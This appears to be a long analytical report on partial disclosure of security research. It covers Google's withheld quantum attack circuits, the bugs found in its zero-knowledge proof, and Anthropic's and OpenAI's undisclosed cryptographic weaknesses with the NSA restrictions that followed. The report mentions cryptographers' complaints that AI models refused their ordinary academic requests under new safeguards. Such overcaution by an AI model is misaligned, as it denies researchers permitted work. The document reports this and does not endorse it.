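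Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found two kinds of mistake in the checking program. Every operation in a circuit has a code number from 0 to 17, but Google's program did not check that the numbers were in this range, probably to save computing time. Ryan could use certain numbers outside the range to make the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it, and his circuit actually used about six million of these gates.

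The program also did not check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. If all three are the same, the gate sets that qubit to zero whatever it held before. A real quantum gate cannot do this, because it must be reversible. Once Ryan could erase qubits freely, he no longer had to design a quantum circuit. He built the addition from ordinary logic and then, with some effort, reduced the number of qubits to just below Google's.

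Ryan could have forged a proof for any gate count. He chose zero, which made the forgery obvious, but a dishonest group could have claimed one million and caused a panic, because readers could not have told its proof from a real one.

Google corrected the checking program. The revised paper, dated 17 April, gives proofs for the same two circuits with a new verification key, the number that identifies which checking program produced a proof. Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. The bugs had made cheating possible, but there was no evidence that Google had cheated, and its circuits still passed after the fix. For about two weeks, though, the public proof had established less than it appeared to, and readers had been relying on Google's honesty. Ryan concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead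 of scientific experts. He found the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation.

### How the secret came out

Craig Gidney, who discovered the improvement, explained in a blog post of 1 June, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, why it was withheld (Gidney 2026). He had found a much more efficient way to add curve points about a year earlier and intended to publish it, as he had with similar work. For the first time, people he did not name questioned whether he should. He thought it unlikely that a quantum computer able to break cryptography would exist within years, but he put the chance above 10 per cent, and accepted that this was high enough to matter to anyone responsible for security. If such a machine did come soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have switched to quantum-resistant cryptography in time, and the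 details could help attackers more than defenders. The team settled on the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise. Gidney was easy to persuade, partly because he had always wanted to publish one.

He and his colleagues did not expect the secret to last the year. Quantum circuits for different purposes use the same components, so an improvement to one tends to improve others. The most resource-intensive step in adding curve points is a multiplication, and four months before the announcement Google had explained how to multiply using less space in a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. Gidney wrote that anyone could uncover the secret if they "read over our prior papers and put two and two together".

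André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria in Rennes, did so in about two months. His paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), supports Gidney's account. It credits the main idea to the earlier Google paper and adds some arithmetic shortcuts that he believed were new. His circuits needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Google had published only upper limits, so outsiders could not be sure this was a real improvement, but Gidney, who knew the actual figures, confirmed that Schrottenloher had reduced the gate count slightly. Schrottenloher released his code and declined to debate Google's reasons for secrecy, saying only that he was following the earlier practice of making results fully reproducible.

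The announcement itself probably helped Schrottenloher, who had helped design the 1,100-qubit circuit that needed more than 100 billion gates. He learned from Google's paper that the conventional form of Shor's algorithm could come close to that number of qubits with about a thousandth of the gates, and he noted that the paper was explicit about using that form. The dates also suggest that knowing such a circuit was feasible helped considerably. The crucial hint had been in print for four months without anyone publishing a comparable circuit, but one appeared two months after Google's announcement. This is a single case, and Schrottenloher did not say when he started, but few other cases separate the effect of a result from the effect of a hint so clearly.

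In late May the company Eigen Labs launched the ECDSA.Fail contest, which invited anyone to design a better circuit for adding curve points. More than 100 people took part, directing AI agents that did most of the work. Entrants tried to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, and by 26 July their best score was less than half of Google's. Long and colleagues credit the main idea to the earlier Google paper and to Schrottenloher's adaptation of it, so the entrants had not found the secret independently.

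| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 |
| Long and colleagues, best contest score by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 |
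| Long and colleagues, the same circuit adapted for the attack | 1,162 | 1.7 |

The winning circuit solved a slightly easier problem, because the contest supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. The adapted version lacks this advantage and still scores about a third below Google's, although the groups count resources differently. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), published in September, reports about 45 per cent less work than Google's limit for its low-gate circuit, but warns that the two are not strictly comparable.

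According to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*, the contest judged entries with the checking program that Google had written for its proof. AI agents make the fastest progress when software can score each attempt automatically. Anyone who proves a result in this way has to publish such a program, so Google had in effect given the contestants an automatic scorer as well as a target score.

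### Whether withholding was worth it

When Aaronson heard about Google's plan, he thought of Frisch and Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. He wondered whether quantum computing was about to reach the same point. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected disagreed strongly, telling him that their field had decades of experience with the question and that "the answer is that you publish". They said that perhaps publication should frighten people who were still using vulnerable systems. Babbush and colleagues observed that Aaronson had recently wavered between total secrecy and full openness. Aaronson doubted that the secret would last once other groups knew that a smaller circuit existed.

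The comparison with Frisch and Peierls is fairly weak. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that they were hiding the fact that a bomb was feasible, while physicists already believed that quantum computers were feasible. Google had also published the size of machine an attack needed, which is equivalent to the number Frisch and Peierls kept secret, the amount of uranium a bomb needed. Anyone who runs a website can respond to Google's estimate by replacing the site's cryptography, but publishing the 1940 estimate would have given ordinary people no way to protect themselves.

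Defenders responded to the result without seeing the method. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the internet, told TIME that the news was "a real shock" and that his company would have to speed up its efforts considerably, Ostrovsky (2026) reported. Symbolic Software began advising all its clients to build new systems with post-quantum cryptography, but it worried about the precedent. It said Google's team was very credible, but that less trustworthy groups would use the same approach if it became normal. Other cryptographers would then be unable to audit a claim and could only verify what the prover had chosen to prove.

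Gidney came to think that withholding had negligible benefits and many drawbacks. He gave three reasons. Announcing a secret attracts attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing it could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Sometimes knowing that a solution exists is enough to help someone find it, as when the mathematician George Dantzig solved two open problems because he had mistaken them for homework. And if large quantum computers already existed, criminals and governments could use a proof to identify whom to threaten for the method. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-wrote both the Google paper and the contest paper, called the episode "academic censorship with ZK" (zero-knowledge proofs). Ryan added that scientists can improve on a published method much more easily than on a hidden one, and that a proof is no substitute for eventually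 disclosing the details.

Gidney's judgement seems right in this case, mainly because the two months of secrecy after the announcement were useless. They prevented no attacks, since nobody has a machine that could run the circuits, and they were too short for any large organisation to replace its cryptography. Withholding the method would have helped only if it had stayed secret until such a machine existed, which was unlikely because Google had already published the main idea.

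The harm from partial disclosure is harder to establish. Gidney blamed the paper for the contest, but full publication in March would also have drawn attention and given contestants a better starting point, so the attack might have come to need fewer resources even sooner. Scientists lost access to Gidney's circuits for about a year, but for most of that time they did not know the circuits existed.

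## The encryption weaknesses announced by Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which algorithms were weak or how much easier an attack had become, so outsiders could not judge how serious the weaknesses were. When Google withheld its quantum circuits in March, it published the size of machine that an attacker would need. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much of the result as well as the method. Within days the dispute had widened from what researchers should publish to whether the US government should limit the research.

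### From private reports to public warnings

The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios on 6 December that private talks had begun in the summer. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they reported their findings promptly, but have not said when.

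On 2 December, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced in a joint statement on the NSA's website that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The same day, the NSA also urged operators of the government's classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued this warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

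Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's warning that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report that by 3 December British officials had also confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery, and that they too saw no immediate threat. Nobody had yet said officially who had made the discoveries.

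### What the companies disclosed and withheld

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same short statement on 5 December. They disclosed that:

- their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months", while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
- the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and are not an immediate threat to the public;
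- the government's announcement of 2 December referred to these findings, and the companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when;
- both companies would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their critical systems sooner;
- they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

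The companies said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They also left out the names of the affected algorithms and the cost of an attack, without explaining why. The dates may be sensitive because they could help rivals estimate how capable a model must be to find such weaknesses, and would show the public how long officials had known.

Anthropic and OpenAI said they looked for weaknesses because they wanted to know what their models could do before releasing them, and because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They added that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

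Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026), a blog post of 9 December, separates the companies' claims that readers can check from those they have to take on trust. There is fairly good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because American and British officials confirmed it, as did Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed. Outsiders have much less evidence about how severe the weaknesses are.

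The companies might have found it hard to offer proof. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about some earlier findings, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify. If it runs in a few hours, its discoverers can release the code and let anyone check that it recovers secret keys. An attack that speeds up a calculation but leaves it impractical is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Anthropic and OpenAI could have demonstrated a practical attack without revealing the method, by recovering keys that outsiders had chosen. They said there was no immediate threat, which suggests that they may not have had a practical attack.

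### The lattice finding that Anthropic published

Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings in full. They concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers build codes on problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. Two of the US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

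Anthropic shared the findings on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). According to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026), the group advises researchers on how to disclose an advance and alert the people it affects. On 30 November Anthropic published its papers and CIRG published its review, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

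Anthropic's main finding was a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices. Leaving out smaller factors, the number of steps it needs is

n^(p × log n),

where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and p grows with the number of blocks. In the two standards n is 256. Taking logarithms to base 2, the attack then needs 2 to the power 64p steps. If designers doubled n to 512, it would need 2 to the power 81p, so the exponent would rise by only about a quarter. Cryptographers had believed that enlarging the blocks would add much more security than that.

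In practice this hardly matters yet, because the standards reach higher security levels by adding blocks and keep n fixed. The attack is also impractical. CIRG estimated that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

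CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level they could support, to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are useful evidence, but researchers seldom publish them.

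Neither company has explained in detail why it published one kind of finding and withheld the other. The most likely reason is that only the withheld weaknesses affect cryptography now in use. Anthropic's earlier paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and noted that neither affected any production system.

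The two findings also differ in who needs the details. A company can abandon an old algorithm without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, but standards bodies can't judge whether lattices are a safe replacement without seeing the best attacks on them. Publishing the lattice papers therefore helped defenders directly, although CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon. The government's role may also have mattered, because the companies consulted officials about disclosing the December findings.

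Even the lattice finding caused alarm before Anthropic published it. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Nature ran a speculative story on 26 November about a possible cryptographic breakthrough. A cryptic social media post then pointed readers to CIRG's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Many people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel blamed commentators who had not waited for the disclosure, and argued that responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing yet. People could at least check these rumours against CIRG's assessment, but they had nothing similar for the December findings.

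### Reactions to a result without details

The official messages of 2 December seemed to conflict. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice referred to "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two are compatible, because the NSA was describing the new discoveries together with quantum computers, and it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Such a threat can be serious without being immediate, but few readers would have compared the wording closely enough to notice.

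The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, added little on 3 December. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agency named no algorithms. NIST said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, but the research it assessed appears to be the lattice papers, not the private findings. It also told organisations to move faster and promised a shorter timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

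Neither company had named an algorithm in its statement, so experts tried to work out what was affected. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness might affect common elliptic curves and might be exploitable without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word in their own sense. On 7 December The New York Times identified elliptic curves as an area of concern.

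Valsorda's inference shows how hard it is to warn defenders about a weakness without revealing it. The NSA had to tell operators which algorithms to replace, and its list gave experts a clue about where the weakness might be. The list could also have misled them, because the agency already wanted operators to replace many of those algorithms.

Schneier's caution about "broken" matters because cryptographers use the word for any attack that takes significantly less computation than a system's designers intended. The best published attack by ordinary computers on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about ten trillion years. To take two invented examples, a new method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years at the same speed, and one that needed 2⁷⁰ would take about 20 minutes. Cryptographers could call the curve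 broken in either case, but the 40,000-year attack would be a reason to replace it over several years, while the 20-minute attack would be an emergency.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. However, most of them had little evidence of any kind. Soghoian understood that people who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

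Investors could not judge the danger either, because the companies had not said whether the weaknesses affected Bitcoin's elliptic curve. Bitcoin fell sharply after the announcement of 2 December. On 5 December, after the companies' statement, it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Google's researchers had warned in March that an alarming claim without evidence could damage confidence in a cryptocurrency in this way.

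### What defenders could do without the method

Defenders already had a remedy in NIST's post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the NSA's programme for national security systems had a 1 January deadline. In new guidance, the agency told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some widely used to secure websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also brought their plans forward.

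An organisation could respond without knowing the withheld method. It could list where it used older cryptography, replace the most important systems first, and make it easier to change algorithms again. It also had good reason to hurry with anything that had to stay secret for years, because an adversary can store encrypted messages and read them once an attack is available.

The missing details still made planning harder. An organisation that needed several years to switch could not tell whether strengthening its existing systems in the meantime, for example with larger keys, would help, or whether a rushed replacement was worth the risk. Soghoian feared an effort as large as the Y2K repairs, when companies fixed their software before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A hasty change can shut down important systems, so exaggerating the threat could do harm as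 well as understating it.

If the companies had named the affected algorithms and said roughly what resources an attack would need, they would have answered many of these questions. But rivals would also have learned where to search and how much they could hope to gain. In the bakery example, this is like saying that the improvement came from fermentation. The companies have not said whether they found an attack that runs on ordinary computers or a quantum one. An attack that runs on ordinary computers would be usable much sooner, which may be why they disclosed less than Google.

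### From withholding findings to limiting research

Keeping a method secret achieves little if anyone can ask a commercial AI model to rediscover it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models, to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Press reports described much broader limits, but most relied on anonymous sources.

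The Financial Times reported on 4 December that the NSA had asked leading AI laboratories to suspend their research on cryptography, except for work by small groups cooperating with the agency. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs 2026) includes this in a timeline of the dispute. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. He added that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and build on it.

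On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two people familiar with the matter (republished as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). They said Google's work had more or less stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If so, either Anthropic had finished its lattice research before then or the pause did not cover it.

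The same people said the NSA was considering three further measures:

- requiring US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work;
- limiting the ability of commercial customers to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI;
- requiring that the NSA see any significant AI-assisted code-breaking discovery first.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, which doesn't mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast released the same day that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

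The NSA replied publicly on 8 December. According to Grubbs, it said that its work with AI laboratories was meant to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and it denied trying to slow technological progress. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, described this as pushing back on reports that the agency had asked for a pause. But the statement does not quite rule out such a request, since the agency could have made it to prevent theft. The same day, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, suggested that governments and national laboratories might keep some dangerous AI capabilities to themselves, including the ability to break encryption.

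Anthropic's new limits are better documented, because the company announced them itself. Grubbs, writing on 8 December, quotes its revised usage policy, which bars customers from using Claude models to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that its security depends on. The rule also covers the post-quantum standards, and applies even to customers in Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals. Anthropic said it did not intend to stop people from adding encryption to an app or looking for bugs in cryptographic code, but conceded that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory.

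Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model. Cryptographers are a tiny share of its customers, so the change could stop much of their work and still affect that few sessions.

### The NSA and academic cryptography in the 1970s and 1980s

The NSA had tried once before to influence what cryptographers published. Governments did nearly all serious cryptographic research in secret until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA the next year. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting such work could break arms export rules. He wrote as a private member, and the NSA said it had not asked him to. The MIT group temporarily stopped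 mailing out its paper. At a conference that autumn, Hellman presented his students' papers himself to shield the students from legal risk.

In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two privately developed encryption inventions, one of them by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew both after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an agreement with universities. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education proposed that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors submitted papers, but public research continued to grow.

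In 1987 the army obtained a secrecy order on three Israeli researchers' patent application for a zero-knowledge method, though they had already presented the work abroad. The government soon withdrew the order. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and somebody then posted the paper on the internet.

The proposed right to see discoveries first resembles the voluntary review system of 1981, except that the NSA may now want to make it compulsory. Researchers would also find it harder to refuse. A cryptographer in 1981 needed little more than paper, a computer and a library, so he or she could ignore the NSA. Now a handful of companies control access to the strongest AI models, so the government could restrict thousands of researchers who rely on those models by persuading three or four firms.

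The comparison is less helpful for judging danger. Much of the work that worried the NSA in the 1970s gave people new ways to protect their messages, and publishing it led to the cryptography that now secures the internet. The 2026 findings are attacks on that cryptography. Someone could support publishing RSA and still want to withhold a method of breaking it.

### The arguments over new limits

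Officials and companies have a reasonable case for temporary limits. Replacing the affected cryptography will take years, and an attacker who stole or reproduced the findings in the meantime could read private messages or forge signatures. AI companies are attractive targets for foreign spies. Customers could also use a model that can find new attacks to obtain ones they would never have discovered alone, so withholding papers without restricting the model might not be enough.

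Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts part of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomed coordination with security agencies and called responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time, but distinguished caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and she argued that nobody can contain mathematics within national borders or a few laboratories. *Fortune* disclosed alongside her article that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, although they were restricting their own models at the same time.

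Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, called the safety concerns legitimate but thought broad restrictions could be catastrophic for public research. Engineers need to understand an attack, find vulnerable systems and design replacements, and AI models could help with all three. Colleagues had already told him that the models now refused their ordinary academic requests. He expected large companies such as Google to negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers could not get. He thought that in the longer run young cryptographers would study outside the United States, while others would join AI companies and work in secret.

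In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Castro (2026) argued that limits would leave Americans more exposed because fewer researchers could find weaknesses. He cited two past disputes. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys it would hold, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. In 2013 leaked documents showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard, which NIST then withdrew. These cases are good evidence that outsiders should be free to examine government cryptography, but weaker evidence that researchers should publish every attack immediately, which Castro did not propose.

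Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders also thought controls would hurt national security. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates measure general ability, and a Chinese laboratory might be further behind, or ahead, in code-breaking. But two American companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third laboratory could probably do the same before most organisations finish replacing their systems.

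This makes a long pause hard to justify unless it speeds up the repairs. A short pause could be worthwhile if it gave companies time to secure their models and officials time to warn the operators of critical systems. Limits on customers are easier to defend if vetted cryptographers can still get access, but Anthropic's new rule does not appear to allow that.

Security clearances would be another problem, because many of the field's leading researchers are not American. One of Reuters' sources said some of them could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. American atomic law has allowed something similar since 1946, but foreign researchers could avoid this by working outside the United States.

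The NSA has asked to see discoveries first, but it breaks foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could use a new attack before anyone repaired the weakness. Soghoian asked whether the agency had already known about these weaknesses and kept them secret, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but he thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

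## What the cases share and where they differ

Nobody can yet say whether Anthropic and OpenAI were right to withhold their findings, because the findings were still secret in early December 2026. The earlier secrets each lasted between a month and six years. The table below has two rows for language models because OpenAI withheld a trained model in 2019 and a training method in 2024.

| Case | Disclosed | Withheld | Who could rediscover it | Could defenders act without the method? | Who could check the claim | How long the secret lasted | How it ended |
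|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission pact, 1939 | Fission, then the release of neutrons | The number of neutrons per fission | At least three laboratories | No defence existed | The few laboratories with the equipment | About a month | Paris refused to join, and both groups published |
| Physicists' censorship, 1940 | Harmless papers only | Reactor, carbon and plutonium papers | Physicists in several countries | No defence existed | A private circle of physicists | Up to six years | The journal printed the papers after the war |
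| Smyth Report, 1945 | The physics and the routes that worked | Most of the engineering and the weapon's design | States with large industries | Citizens could debate policy, but no defence existed | Anyone, since the bombings had proved the main claim | Four years, with leaks to spies throughout | The Soviet Union tested a bomb |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | That H5N1 could spread between ferrets | The mutations and methods | Skilled flu laboratories, number unknown | Partly | Editors, reviewers and official advisers | Four to six months | The journals published in full |
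| GPT-2, 2019 | Most of the method and smaller models | The full model, code and data | More than five groups | Partly | Research partners | Six months | Two graduates released a copy |
| o1, 2024 | Test scores and the general approach | The training procedure | Several large laboratories | Unclear, with nothing specific to repair | Users, by testing the model | Four months | DeepSeek published its own method |
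| Google's quantum attack, March 2026 | The size of machine needed | The circuits | Several specialists | Yes | Anyone, through a proof that was flawed for two weeks | Two months | A researcher in France published similar circuits |
| Encryption weaknesses, December 2026 | That some cryptography is weak | The algorithms, the cost of an attack and the method | At least two companies | Yes, but with little guidance on priorities | Officials and a few people they briefed | Still secret | – |

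The secrets that lasted for years either required factories to exploit or dated from a war that cut rivals off from one another's journals. When a few specialists could redo the work with computers or ordinary laboratory equipment, the secret lasted six months at most. Only the physicists of 1940 withheld their papers for as long as they had planned. Another group ended the secret in the 1939 case, both language model cases and Google's case.

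This record probably makes secrets look more fragile than they are, because secrets that are kept rarely become famous cases. The NSA, for example, probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, years before academic researchers published it. The benefits of withholding are also harder to observe than harms such as forged proofs and false alarms, because an attack that never happened leaves no record.

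### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a piece of knowledge is more useful to people who want to do harm or to people trying to prevent it. Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, or to those who can't use it. Attackers' ability to use it depends on whether they read and understand research, how much money, equipment and further knowledge they would need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge to their own purposes. For example, a description of a detector may help someone evade it.

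Defenders likewise gain nothing if they already had the knowledge or cannot apply it. Their benefit also depends on how many more people would start working on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard that solution would be to spread.

These last two factors vary widely between fields. The maker of a program can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out, from one ordinary key, the master key that opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. He came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe's most extreme example is uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing the details would have helped India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without helping anyone defend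 against a nuclear attack.

Elliptic-curve cryptography falls between software and locks. Defenders already have a replacement, but thousands of organisations have to install it, and some hardware is hard to update. The bird flu papers are harder to classify, because experts disagreed about whether knowing the mutations would help laboratories monitor the virus.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse and its prevention. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing. They also do not say how to weigh the factors, so two people could agree on every factor and still reach different decisions.

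### Which hazards withholding a method can prevent

Bostrom catalogues ways that true information can do harm, but doesn't weigh them against the benefits. He distinguishes between data, idea and attention hazards, and this distinction shows what partial disclosure can achieve. Withholding a method guards mainly against data hazards, such as a toxin's genetic sequence or the design of an industrial plant. It doesn't protect against idea hazards, where just knowing that something is possible is dangerous. It may also create an attention hazard, because announcing that something is secret can show people where to look.

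Several of his other categories also apply:

- In an "enemy hazard", information strengthens an adversary. In an "intellectual property hazard", it costs a firm its advantage. An AI company that publishes a training method may face both, which is why outsiders find its motives so hard to judge.
- In a "knowing-too-much hazard", holding information makes someone a target. Gidney had this in mind when he warned that a proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten.
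- In a "norm hazard", exceptions weaken fragile habits of truthful reporting. Symbolic Software's worry that less trustworthy groups would copy Google is an example. Bostrom thinks this may be the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry, if such a commitment is right at all.

Bostrom also points out that the danger sometimes comes from having only part of the information, in which case the best response may be to provide more. He was thinking of cases such as unequal information in health insurance, but the December 2026 announcement fits as well. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, reported that the lack of details led to increasingly dire speculation online. Some people feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. An estimate of what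 an attack would cost might have calmed those fears, or shown that they were justified.

False information falls outside Bostrom's definition, but the botulinum researchers withheld a sequence to prevent a danger that turned out not to exist. A group deciding what to withhold therefore has to consider that its finding may be wrong.

### Counting months of exposure

Suppose a group finds a weakness in a product that many people use. Its exposure is the number of months in which attackers can act before defences are ready:

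exposure = month when defences are ready − month when attackers are ready,

or zero if the defences are ready first. In this invented example, defenders need 12 months from the day they learn of the weakness, whether or not they see the method. Attackers who read the full method need two months, and those who know only the result need eight months to rediscover it. If the group says nothing, an adversary finds the weakness in month 18, and defenders learn of it only then.

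| What the group does | Attackers ready (month) | Defences ready (month) | Exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Publishes the result only | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Says nothing | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Warns defenders privately | 18 | 12 | 0 |

Silence delays attackers as long as any other option, but it gives the worst outcome because defenders waste the first 18 months. A private warning gives the best outcome because it lets defenders start at once without telling attackers anything.

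A private warning is less reliable than it appears in the table. If news of the weakness leaks in month 3, attackers who then need eight months will be ready in month 11, leaving one month of exposure. That is still better than the alternatives. A bigger problem is that the warning protects only the people who receive it. An organisation that was not warned would start in month 18 and face 12 months of exposure, as if the group had said nothing. When millions of organisations use the product, the group cannot warn them all in confidence.

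The ranking changes if defenders take much longer without the method, say 20 months. Publishing only the result then gives an exposure of 20 − 8 = 12 months, compared with 10 months for full publication, because withholding the method delays attackers by six months but defenders by eight. The two options would be equal if defenders took 18 months. In general, withholding the method reduces exposure only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders.

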